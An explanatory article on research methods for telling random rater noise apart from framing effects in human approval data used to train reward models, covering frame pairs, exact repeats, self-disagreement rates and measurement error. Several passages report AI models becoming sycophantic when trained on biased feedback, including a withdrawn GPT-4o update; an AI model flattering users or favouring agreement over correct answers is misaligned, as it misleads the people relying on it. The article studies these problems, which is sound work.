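# Separating random rater noise from systematic framing sensitivity in approval data

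## Approval data and the two ways a rating can change

Framing sensitivity is the tendency of a judgment to change with the wording of a question when the substance stays the same. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the textbook example that "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" carry the same information but lead people to different choices. People also change their answers when the wording stays the same, so a changed answer does not by itself show framing sensitivity.

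Suppose that 28% of raters change their verdict on an item when someone rewords it, and that 18% change it when they see the identical wording twice. If every verdict has the same small chance of error, the rewording changes the real verdicts of about 16% of raters. The 28% figure is too high because it includes raters who would have switched anyway. Subtracting 18 from 28 gives 10%, which is too low because random error also hides some real changes.

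Approval data are records of what people or AI models thought of a piece of content. Some are yes-or-no answers, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Others are graded. Participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) rated each chatbot answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In a pairwise choice, the rater picks the better of two answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected about 1,000 of these choices from 87 people, who compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT.

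AI developers collect approvals at scale to train reward models. A reward model scores answers, and the developer fits it so that the answers people approved of score higher. The developer then trains a language model to produce high-scoring answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out the usual method for pairwise choices, which models the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. Reward models can also be trained on yes-or-no verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found that models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from unrelated conversations ranked answers less well than models trained on pairs, but the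 gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples.

### Vocabulary and the basic model

A rater is the person or AI model that gives the approval, and an item is the content being judged, such as an answer, an action, or a policy. A frame is a way of presenting an item that doesn't change the facts relevant to the judgment. A frame pair is two presentations of the same item that differ only in frame. An occasion is one time that a rater sees an item in some frame. An exact repeat is another occasion on which the same rater sees the same item in the same frame.

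Ghafouri and colleagues found extreme cases of both kinds of change in existing datasets. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate the boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this difference to surface wording. They may be right, but the greeting's ratings varied by 90 points with no rewording, and PluriHarms has no exact repeats to show how much its ratings vary when the wording stays the same. The reactor requests also may not be a frame pair, because one involves rapidly increasing reactivity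 and the other maximizing power output, and a rater might think those differ in danger.

A simple additive model keeps the sources of a rating apart. In words:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + item's merit + frame effect + interactions + residual noise

In symbols, for rater r, item i, frame f and occasion o:

Y(r,i,f,o) = μ + L(r) + M(i) + F(f) + I(r,i,f) + ε(r,i,f,o)

Every term after μ is a departure from the overall average. Leniency, L, is how far a rater's marks are above or below everyone else's. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that human scorers of student writing differed more from one another in leniency than AI scorers did. Merit, M, is how well raters in general regard the item, which may differ from its true quality. F is a frame's average effect on ratings across all raters and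 items. The interactions, I, are effects that depend on a particular combination of rater, item and frame, such as one rater's fondness for one item, or a wording that helps one item and hurts another. The remainder, ε, is noise. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists several causes of noise, including ambiguous text, inconsistent human judgment and the random sampling of words by a language model.

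The interactions can be much larger than expected. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) similarly divides the variance in the preferences that AI models state about matters such as shutdown and memory loss. The study put 15 such outcomes to eight models in five question formats, five times each. Of the variance that distinguished one model from another, 87.6% was specific to the combination of model, format and outcome, and only 12.4% would have survived a change of format. The formats ranged from a forced choice to a request for an exchange rate, so they differed far more than rewordings do, and three models were left out of the calculation for lack of usable answers. The result therefore can't serve as an estimate of framing sensitivity in ordinary approval data, but it is a reason not to look only at F.

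In the basic model, only the noise term depends on the occasion. An exact repeat changes nothing else, so the gap between the two ratings is simply

ε(r,i,f,1) − ε(r,i,f,2)

For a frame pair, with frame f₁ on the first occasion and f₂ on the second, the gap is

[F(f₁) − F(f₂)] + [I(r,i,f₁) − I(r,i,f₂)] + [ε(r,i,f₁,1) − ε(r,i,f₂,2)]

Leniency and merit cancel, and so does any fondness of this rater for this item. The first two brackets are the frame's contribution and together make up framing dependence, a difference in the rater's approval that follows the frame and would recur if one repeated the comparison. The difference measured in a frame pair always includes noise as well. Exact repeats give the size of the noise alone, provided that raters judge afresh each time instead of recalling their earlier answer.

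A yes-or-no verdict cannot rise or fall by a few points, so the sum instead describes the rater's tendency to approve, and the noise is the chance variation in the verdict from one occasion to the next. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses such a model, in which each annotator has a personal probability of preferring one of two answers. An annotator whose probability is 0 or 1 always gives the same verdict.

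### Two raters with the same average

Two raters see the same item in ten wordings, and each approves it half the time. The first rates at random, with a 50% chance of approving under every wording. The second responds to the wording, always approving five of the versions and always rejecting the other five.

If each rater sees each of the ten wordings once, the wording-follower approves five and the coin-flipper approves five on average. The coin-flipper is equally likely to produce any pattern of ten verdicts, so it could just as well have produced the wording-follower's record. Comparing verdicts across wordings barely helps. Two different wordings picked at random get different verdicts from the coin-flipper 50% of the time and from the wording-follower 56% of the time, because the wording-follower gives five of the other nine wordings the opposite verdict to the first one picked.

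When both raters see the same ten items again with the same wording, the wording-follower repeats every verdict, while the coin-flipper changes about five and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of changing none. The self-disagreement rate is the share of exact repeats on which a rater's answer changes. It is 50% for the coin-flipper and zero for the wording-follower, even though their approval averages are identical.

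An analyst who had predicted which five wordings would win approval could have suspected framing sensitivity without repeated ratings. Without such a prediction, only repeated ratings can separate framing sensitivity from random noise. Pooling single verdicts from many people does not solve this problem. In the model of *Judging with Confidence*, the average of m labels from independently drawn annotators has variance p(1 − p)/m, where p is the overall probability of preferring a given answer. The variance is the same whether a p of 50% comes from people who waver or from two camps that never do. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in the widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

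### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Collecting more ratings can average out independent noise. If the errors centre on zero, the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so 20 points of noise in a single rating become 2 points in the mean of 100 ratings and 0.2 in the mean of 10,000. In yes-or-no data, however, random errors pull approval toward 50%. With a 10% error rate, an item that 90% of raters truly approve of shows 82% approval. The items keep their order as long as the error rate is the same for all of them, and a reward model can still learn which item people like better.

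When a frame shifts raters' judgments in the same direction, collecting more ratings does not remove the shift from the average. If a wording pleases as many raters as it annoys, the changes cancel in the average, even though individual raters have moved. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calculates the shift caused by a different bias, rater stress, and the same arithmetic applies to framing. If a fraction q of the judgments come from a condition that raises the preference for one answer by δ, the average moves by qδ, regardless of the number of raters. With the paper's illustrative values of q = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, preference for that answer rises from 50% to 53%, and a reward model that fits the data exactly gives it an extra 0.12 in score. If every rater sees the same wording, q is 1, so preference rises from 50% to 65% and the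 extra score is 0.62.

Training can then amplify a systematic bias in ratings. Shapira and colleagues studied raters who favor answers that agree with a belief expressed in the user's question. This bias is close to framing sensitivity, since adding "I think the answer is X" changes the question's presentation but not its correct answer. They proved that the bias can create a reward gap in favor of agreement, and that optimizing against the reward then produces more agreement. In their tests, public reward models scored agreeing answers higher on average than corrections for roughly 30–40% of the prompts that contained a mistaken belief.

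Something similar happened in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals used to train GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the failure to a combination of changes and says that user feedback, which can favor agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so a model trained on those clicks comes to favor flattery. In both cases the bias was systematic, so more clicks of the same kind would not have averaged it out.

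Consistent error can be either less or more harmful than random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats labels that overstate or understate every preference by one step as the milder problem and arbitrary labels as the much harder one, because a one-step shift leaves strong preferences fairly strong. By contrast, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated annotators who consistently scored up to two points too high or too low, and found that they damaged a learned scoring system more than annotators with random noise did.

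The harm from labeling errors seems to depend heavily on which items they affect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this on a public Anthropic collection of about 160,000 pairs of AI answers in which a person had marked the better one. Wu swapped the labels on 30% of the pairs and trained reward models on the result. In one version the swaps fell on easy pairs, where the two answers were furthest apart in reward score; in the other they fell on close pairs. Swaps on close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both of the model types Wu tried, while swaps on easy pairs left it largely intact. For the smaller model, Wu also counted how often the version trained on swapped labels reversed the preference of a version trained on clean labels. This happened on 40% of test pairs after close-pair swaps, 23% after easy-pair swaps, and about 20% after random swaps at the same 30%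 rate. Patterned errors therefore did much more harm than random ones only when they fell on close pairs. Wu's explanation is that close pairs drive a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns.

Wu swapped labels artificially rather than rewording anything, so the experiment tested structured label error, not framing itself. The result applies to framing only if rewording changes close calls more often than clear ones, which is plausible, but Wu did not measure it. Random noise probably also affects close calls more. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 of their choices after three days. They picked the same answer again in 59% of the cases where they had first called it slightly better, and in 74% of those where they had called it much better. With so few repeats, the gap could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction. A cluster of changed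 verdicts on close pairs is therefore evidence of framing only if exact repeats of those same pairs produce fewer changes.

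## Designing the test with frame pairs, exact repeats and controls

Exact repeats need no new writing, but frame pairs are harder to write than they look because the wording must change while the substance stays the same.

### Writing frame pairs and checking their meaning

Suppose raters are asked whether they approve of a clinic using a chatbot to answer patients' questions. In frame A they read that the chatbot answered 90% of a set of test questions correctly, and in frame B that it answered 10% wrongly. These statements aren't equivalent, because a chatbot that answered 90% correctly might have declined to answer the rest. A rater who prefers no answer to a wrong one could then approve under A and reject under B for a good reason. Adding "It answered every question" to both versions makes them equivalent.

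Published wording experiments often change more than the wording. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran several of them. One varied whether affirmative action was for women or for racial minorities, and another varied whether a methadone clinic was two miles or a quarter of a mile from the respondent's home. A respondent who prefers the more distant clinic is not being inconsistent. An experiment contrasting "welfare" with "assistance to the poor" comes closer to a frame pair, though some respondents may think the two terms cover different programs.

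The people who write a frame pair are badly placed to spot differences in substance between the two versions, so independent judges should read both before any rater does. The judges should check whether one version could be true while the other is false, and whether either contains something relevant that the other lacks. Their set should include a few pairs that do differ in substance, to catch judges who call everything equivalent.

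Numbers in frame pairs need special care. In the best-known framing experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. Participants choose between a program that will save 200 of them and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. A second version describes the same programs by how many people will die, so the sure option becomes "400 people will die". In the "saved" version, 72% of participants chose the sure option, compared with 22% in the "die" version.

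The two sure options are equivalent only if 200 means exactly 200. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) reports an experiment with a similar problem in which 64% of participants said they had read the number as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". Someone who reads it as "at least" can switch choices between frames without contradiction, because saving at least 200 people is better than losing at least 400. The framing effect appeared only among participants with this reading. However, participants reported their reading after choosing, and some may have settled on one that suited their choice. When Mandel stated both how many people the sure option would save and how many it would not, "at least" readings fell to 24% and the frame no longer affected choices.

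Adding the word "exactly" seems to do much less. In Mandel's test, with about 38 people per version, the gap between the frames was 32 points without the word and 16 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Exactly*, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people per version and still found a strong framing effect. They also cite a colleague's classroom results from 250 students, of whom 63% chose to save exactly 200 people and only 25% chose to let exactly 400 die. Ambiguous numbers therefore probably don't explain most of the effect, but the word is worth including because it removes one legitimate reason for different answers and takes almost no effort to add.

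### Information that leaks through the choice of words

Two logically equivalent statements can still tell a listener different things. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, point out that a listener learns from the speaker's choice of wording as well as from the content. People tend to mention whatever is more plentiful than expected. In one experiment, participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the outcome. When three rolls came up black and three white, 83% reported the number of black rolls if only one side of the die was black, but only 36% did so if five sides were.

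The argument that follows from this is a short piece of probability. Let C be some background fact that matters to the decision, and suppose that speakers use wording A more often when C is true than when it is false. By Bayes' theorem, hearing A then makes C more likely than hearing B does:

if P(A | C) > P(A | not C), then P(C | A) > P(C | B)

Sher and McKenzie's data on the disease problem suggest how much a speaker's wording reveals about their preference. Participants read a full description of both programs, picked one, and then described the programs to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If speakers are evenly split between the programs, a listener who hears "saved" should put the chance that the speaker favors the sure option at 63%, and one who hears "die" should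 put it at 27%. Anyone who gives weight to the speaker's opinion therefore has a reason to respond differently to the two wordings. Sher and McKenzie treat this result as preliminary because most participants described the gamble in mixed terms that the standard problem doesn't use. They consider the evidence much stronger for descriptions of a single percentage.

*The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. Students rated the value of a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. The average rating was 4.93 out of 10 for "made" and 3.42 for "missed". Other students read one of the wordings and only guessed what percentage of shots a typical player makes. Their guesses averaged 42% after reading "made" and 49% after reading "missed". The researchers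 then showed each guess to a new student, along with a neutral description saying that the player had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. These students rated the player 5.50 on average if the guess they saw came from someone who had read "made", and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". This effect was about half the size of the ordinary one, though the difference between the two effects could have been due to chance. All the students also read that the player's record was "quite unusual", which may have encouraged them to draw inferences.

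Grammar can leak information too. The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" presents boys as the standard. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 1,593 people and found that those who were better at detecting such implications were also more likely to accept them. To measure this skill, they asked participants which of two sentences a journalist with a given belief would write, and what a journalist who wrote a given sentence probably believed.

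The same kinds of question can be used to check frame pairs. In the clinic example, one group of judges would read frame A and another frame B. Both would estimate how well a typical chatbot does on the test and say whether the writer seems to want the clinic to use it. If the groups give different answers, the two wordings are conveying different information. One remedy is to put the missing information into both frames, for example by stating the typical score. Leong and colleagues found a weaker framing effect among people who knew a lot about basketball, who presumably had less need to guess. Another remedy is to tell raters that a computer picked the wording at random, which gives those who believe it no reason to infer anything from the choice of words.

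A shift caused only by leaked information can still distort approval data, because the raters' answers depend on the wording. But it isn't a sign of poor judgment, and the two versions aren't a proper pair under the definition of a frame used here.

### Showing each rater one frame or both

In a one-frame design, half of the raters see A and half see B. In a both-frames design, every rater sees both. Suppose that 100 raters would respond in one of these two ways:

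| | Approve under both | Approve only under A | Approve only under B | Reject under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few raters change | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Most raters change | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

In both rows, 60 raters approve under A and 50 under B, so the net shift is 10 points. But 10 raters change their answer in the top row, and 90 do in the bottom row. A one-frame design estimates only the totals, 60% and 50%, so it cannot distinguish the rows. In general, if the approval rates are a and b, the share of raters who change their answer can range from |a − b| to the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b.

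The same limit makes it hard to study who is susceptible to framing. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, gave 190 students and then 316 online workers one frame each of a problem like the disease one. They counted a choice as frame-consistent if the person took the sure option in the positive frame or the gamble in the negative frame. Measures of thinking style did not predict these choices. But someone who always takes the sure option would count as frame-consistent in the positive frame without being sensitive to framing, so the study is weak evidence about who is susceptible.

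Showing raters both frames has a drawback, because they can compare the two. *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003) showed participants one frame in its first study and both in its second. As Mandel and Kapler recount, people who enjoy effortful thinking were just as susceptible to framing as others when they saw one frame, but gave more consistent answers when they saw both. LeBoeuf and Shafir argued that thinking helps people notice an inconsistency but not resist a frame. If so, a both-frames design will understate the effect of wording on careful people who see only one version, as raters normally do in approval data.

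In a both-frames design with random order, the first answers alone give an ordinary one-frame comparison. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009) note in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?* that each person gives their first answer before having any chance to compare the frames. The sample is smaller, though, because this comparison ignores all the later answers.

### The recommended layout

The best layout for most purposes has each rater judge every item four times, twice in frame A and twice in frame B. The session has four rounds, and each item appears once per round in shuffled order, so the other items serve as fillers between its appearances. Shuffling can still put an item at the end of one round and the start of the next, so the software should enforce a minimum gap. The right gap depends on how long raters remember their answers, which the next section covers.

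Two As and two Bs can come in six orders: AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BBAA, BABA and BAAB. Each order should occur equally often, so that each frame appears equally often in every round and fatigue or growing strictness isn't mistaken for a frame effect. Using all six also makes the average gap between exact repeats equal to the average gap between differently framed versions. With only ABBA and BAAB, exact repeats would be two rounds apart on average and differently framed versions one and a half. If opinions drift over time, this difference would inflate the noise estimate and hide some of the real framing effect.

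The order of the answer options also needs balancing. Mandel and Kapler varied which program participants saw first, because earlier research had found that people can favor the option at the top. In a design with exact repeats, this order should vary between raters but stay fixed for any one rater and item, so that the repeats are exact.

The test also includes two controls. A placebo rewording changes the text in a way that shouldn't matter, such as "Of the test questions, the chatbot answered 90% correctly." A change of substance, such as cutting the chatbot's score from 90% to 60%, should clearly move approval. Both can use the same four-round pattern, with the control version replacing frame B. With 40 items, a rater might see 24 as frame pairs, eight with the placebo and eight with the change of substance, making 160 judgments in total. Other raters would get a different allocation,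 so that every item takes each role.

| Part of the design | What it shows | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame A twice | Self-disagreement under A | No noise baseline for A |
| Frame B twice | Self-disagreement under B | A confusing wording looks like a persuasive one |
| Both frames to the same rater | Cross-frame switch rate | Only the net shift remains |
| Placebo rewording | Reaction to any change of text | Reactions to mere novelty count as framing |
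| Change of substance | Whether raters respond to content | A null result may only mean that nobody was reading |

The test should include exact repeats of both frames, because repeating only frame A to save time can make random noise look like a framing effect. Suppose that half of the raters truly approve of an item and half don't, regardless of the frame, but frame B is confusing. Raters give the wrong answer 5% of the time under A and 20% of the time under B. They will then change their answers on 9.5% of exact repeats of A, 32% of exact repeats of B, and 23% of cross-frame comparisons. An analyst with only the A repeats would compare 23% with 9.5% and report a large framing effect, although no rater's true opinion depends on the frame. The average of the two repeat rates is about 21%, which accounts for nearly all of the cross-frame switching.

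*The transaction test* (Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a study can mislead without a neutral comparison. In its online experiment, 7,430 participants in six European countries first stated how much data protection was worth to them, then chose between two entertainment packages. One package protected their data for 2.50 euros less than their stated value, so by their own figures they should always have taken it. When people had time to think, 47% chose wrongly under manipulative website designs, but so did 38% under a plain design. Attributing the whole 47% to manipulation would have overstated its effect about fivefold.

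The change of substance should be large. In the methadone experiment that Jordan and colleagues reran, moving the clinic from a quarter of a mile to two miles away raised support by only 5 to 11 points out of 100 among people who saw one version. An effect that small could go undetected even if raters were paying attention. Questions with a clear right answer can also check attention. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* (Wyszynski and Diederich, 2022) analyzed data from 55 students who each made 480 quick decisions about versions of the disease problem. A fifth of the decisions were catch trials, which 12 students failed. The remaining 43 took the gamble in 60.1% of the problems about deaths and 39.9% of those about survival.

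### Whether raters notice and force themselves to be consistent

The usual objection to showing raters both frames is that they will notice the resemblance and repeat their earlier answer to look consistent. Wyszynski and Diederich list the standard precautions: a delay between the frames, filler questions, or a shuffled mix of different problems. They note that framing effects are often smaller in both-frames designs even with these precautions. Their data came from a design that varied the number of people at risk and the odds, so that few problems looked alike.

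Masking may not achieve much. In *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018) ran three experiments on disease-type problems and descriptions of a single attribute. They found framing effects without any masking or delay, and no convincing evidence that masking was worth the effort. They suggest that participants may not regard the two versions as the same question, which would again make equivalence the problem.

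Lambdin and Shaffer tested whether people see through these designs. They gave 72 students both versions of three classic problems and asked what the researcher was hoping to find. Under lenient marking, 32% worked it out for the disease problem, 7% for a problem about child custody, and 3% for a problem about lotteries. Yet more than half of 46 members of a professional society for decision research called the custody problem completely transparent. Asking raters at the end what they thought the study was about is therefore better than relying on a researcher's hunch.

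In a separate experiment, 89 students answered both versions of the same problems, and Lambdin and Shaffer concluded that the two designs lead to the same findings. However, their figures for the disease problem suggest that the framing effect shrank after the first answer. In first answers, 76% of students chose the sure option in the "saved" version and 27% in the "die" version, a gap of 49 points. Across all answers the figures were 62% and 34%, which implies 48% and 40% for second answers, a gap of 8 points. The effect did not shrink in the lottery problem, which merged some outcomes to make the worse of two gambles look better. In first answers, 96% chose the better gamble in the plain version and 39% in the disguised one, and the implied figures for second answers are 95% and 27%. The effect shrank in the problem that more students saw through, as the objection predicts, but two problems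 are too few to establish a rule.

Jordan and colleagues provide much better evidence. They ran six political experiments on 13,163 US adults in three samples. Each respondent answered two randomly chosen experiments once and the other four twice. In three of the experiments, people who answered twice saw both wordings. In the other three, they answered the same question before and after reading some information. Answering twice shrank the effects by about 20% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. For the three wording experiments alone, the estimated reduction was 15%, which could be due to chance. It rises to 23% if one outlier is excluded, the methadone experiment in one sample, where asking twice made the effect much larger. In the most representative sample, asking twice reduced the advantage of "assistance to the poor" over "welfare" from 20 points to 16.

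In return, the standard error fell by about half, which would otherwise take four times as many respondents. This trade improves accuracy unless the effect is large. If T is the true effect and s is the standard error of a one-frame design, the both-frames design has a bias of 0.2T and a standard error of 0.5s. Its expected squared error is 0.04T² + 0.25s², compared with s² for the one-frame design, so it is more accurate whenever T is less than about 4.3s. Either design would detect an effect larger than that.

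The distance between the repeated questions, which ranged from zero to 20 short survey items, hardly mattered. If anything, the effects were very slightly smaller at longer distances. Many people also seem not to track their own answers. In the three experiments that repeated the same question, 30% of respondents changed their answer, some of them because of what they had just read, and half of those who changed said their view had stayed about the same. The shrinkage was concentrated among people who correctly reported whether they had changed. This suggests that memory is a cause, although Jordan and colleagues warn that the information itself affected who reported correctly.

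Raters may recognize exact repeats more easily than rewordings, which is a bigger danger for a noise test. Suppose that noise alone would change 18% of answers. If raters recognize a third of the exact repeats and copy their earlier answers, but recognize none of the rewordings, answers will change on 12% of the repeats and 18% of the rewordings. The six-point difference is noise, but it will look like framing. Fillers reduce this risk by making exact repeats harder to recognize, and the placebo rewording can expose it. If the placebo also changes 18% of answers, the extra switching comes from the loss of a memory cue, not from the frame.

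## Measuring how often raters disagree with themselves

For yes-or-no verdicts, the noise baseline is the self-disagreement rate, w. If 100 raters judge an item twice in the same frame and 18 change their answer, w is 18%. AI researchers rarely calculate it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves, although the figure would have been irrelevant to many of the others.

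### From an error rate to a self-disagreement rate

Suppose that each rater has a settled opinion of an item and reports the opposite with probability e. Two answers from the same rater then differ only if exactly one of them is an error. The chance that the earlier answer is wrong and the later one right is e(1 − e), and the reverse is equally likely, so

w = 2e(1 − e)

With an error rate of 10%, w is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. This is slightly less than twice the error rate, because a rater who makes the same error both times appears consistent. Solving for e gives

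e = (1 − √(1 − 2w)) / 2

provided that raters are right more often than wrong. Under this model w cannot exceed 50%, the rate for someone who answers by flipping a coin.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that all raters make them equally often. If half of the raters never err and the other half err 20% of the time, the average error rate is still 10%, but w falls to 16%.

People who truly approve may also err at a different rate from people who truly reject. Biemer, in *Simple Response Variance*, a lecture on how census statisticians measure response error, gives a formula that allows for this. If a share π of raters truly approve and wrongly reject with probability θ, while the others wrongly approve with probability φ, then

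w = 2[πθ(1 − θ) + (1 − π)φ(1 − φ)]

Suppose 72% of raters truly approve of an item and everyone errs 10% of the time. Observed approval is then 67.6%, and the rate at which raters disagree with themselves (w) is 18%. Both figures would be the same if 78% truly approved and only they made errors, or if 55% truly approved and only those who truly disapproved made errors. One pair of repeated ratings per rater therefore gives a usable noise baseline, but it isn't enough to determine how many people truly approve.

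With more than two repeats, the analyst compares every pair of answers. A rater who approves k times out of m has a self-disagreement rate of 2k(m − k) / [m(m − 1)]. Someone who approves eight times out of ten disagrees with themselves on 36% of pairs, although 80% of their answers match their usual choice. Studies often report the share of answers that match the usual choice, which makes raters look more consistent.

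### The index of inconsistency

A low w can be misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer, since there is then little room for answers to differ. Survey statisticians therefore divide w by the disagreement they would expect between independent answers. If a share p of answers are approvals, two independent answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the index of inconsistency is

I = w / [2p(1 − p)]

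In the example with 67.6% approval, independent answers would differ 43.8% of the time, so the index is 0.18 / 0.438, or about 0.41. An index of 0 means that raters always give the same answer again, and an index of 1 means that a rater's earlier answer predicts their next one no better than another rater's answer would.

Biemer explains that the index is also the share of the variance in single verdicts that comes from noise. In the example, 41% of the variance is noise and 59% reflects real differences between raters. The index also equals 1 minus Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Under a different model, in which some people answer at random and everyone else is perfectly consistent, the index is the share who answer at random. That reading requires both groups to approve equally often, and Biemer notes that some statisticians consider this implausible.

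Biemer's example from a 1998 rehearsal for the US census shows how far w and the index can diverge. Among 40,519 people who gave their race twice, only 8% switched between naming one race and naming several, but the index was 0.83 because few people named several. Of those who named several on the census form, 84% named just one the second time. The two answers were not exact repeats, because people filled in the census form themselves but answered an interviewer's questions the second time.

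The index depends on how true opinion is split among raters as well as on how often they make errors. With a 10% error rate, it is 0.36 if true opinion is evenly split and 0.75 if 95% of raters truly approve. The index is useful for judging how much you can learn about a rater from a single verdict, but w is the figure to compare with the cross-frame switch rate.

### The standard error of measurement for graded ratings

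For graded ratings, the baseline is the standard error of measurement (SEM). This is the typical distance between one rating and the average that the same rater would give the item over many occasions. One way to estimate it is to take the standard deviation of the gaps between repeats and divide by √2, because each gap contains the noise of two ratings. Another is to use the test-retest correlation, r, between the ratings on the two occasions:

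SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

Suppose that raters use a 100-point slider, that their ratings on a single occasion have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the correlation between repeated ratings is 0.84. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is then 20 × √(1 − 0.84), or 8 points, and the differences between repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 8 × √2, or 11.3 points. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 95% of repeats fall within 22 points of the original rating. A 15-point difference between a rater's answers under two frames is therefore within the range expected from noise alone.

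An analyst can also count two ratings as the same if they are close enough. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests a tolerance such as 15 points on a 100-point scale. With an SEM of 8, noise alone exceeds that tolerance on 18% of repeats, compared with 38% for a 10-point tolerance and 8% for a 20-point tolerance. Because the choice changes the result this much, the analyst should fix the tolerance before seeing the data and use the same one for exact repeats and frame pairs.

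A high correlation can hide a uniform drift. Suppose a rater gives four items 40, 50, 65 and 80 points on Monday, and 50, 60, 75 and 90 on Friday. The correlation is 1, even though every rating rose by 10 points. Both ways of calculating the SEM give zero, because neither is affected by a change that all the ratings share. Reports should therefore include the average change alongside the SEM.

Correlations also depend on how much raters differ from one another. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. Each dilemma asked whether someone should cause one death to prevent five, and people answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not". The average correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, close to the 0.70 that test designers conventionally accept.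 Yet 49% of ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale.

Dilemmas with higher correlations didn't always have fewer changed ratings. In a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for his organs, only 30% of ratings changed, the fewest of the six, but the correlation was 0.61. In one about pushing a man off a footbridge, 48% changed and the correlation was 0.72. This is probably because most people condemn the surgeon, so raters differ little from one another, which lowers the correlation.

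### How long to wait between repeats

If the interval between repeats is too short, raters repeat answers they remember. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, found that 60% of survey respondents could reproduce an earlier answer after about 20 minutes, and estimated that 17% did so from memory. If 17% of raters copied their earlier answers, a true w of 18% would appear as 15%. Neither longer gaps within the survey nor a task designed to interfere with memory reduced the effect, so filler items may give only limited protection when all repeats fall in one session. Memory might also matter over much longer periods, and Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) tested how well people remembered survey answers after four months.

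Raters become less consistent with themselves over days and weeks. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked people to rate how positive or negative 180 words and phrases were, then to rate them again a few minutes to a few days later. The longer the gap, the more often the ratings differed. Abercrombie and colleagues describe another study, on matching words between translations, in which consistency fell steadily over intervals of one week, two weeks and a month. In both studies, raters may have forgotten their earlier answers, in which case the longer interval gives the better estimate of noise, but some may have changed their minds.

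Real changes of mind raise the baseline rate of self-disagreement. If a share g of raters change their true opinion between the two occasions, the rate rises from w to w + g(1 − 2w). With w at 18% and g at 10%, exact repeats would differ 24% of the time. If the exact repeats are minutes apart and the differently framed versions are a week apart, the extra six points look like a framing effect. If both comparisons span a week, both include the changes of mind, which then can't create a false framing effect but do make a real one harder to detect.

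A third occasion can help separate noise from real change among all the raters whose Monday and Wednesday answers differ, whichever way they switched. If only noise is at work, their Friday answers will match Wednesday's half the time and Monday's the other half, because noisy answers are equally likely to come in any order. If they have all changed their minds for good, their Friday answers will usually match Wednesday's, about 89% of the time with a 10% error rate.

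Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought back 241 of their participants for a third round and found that changes generally did not last. Someone who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. Only about 17% of the changes came from people who said reflection or discussion had changed their mind. Most of the instability over those two weeks was therefore probably noise.

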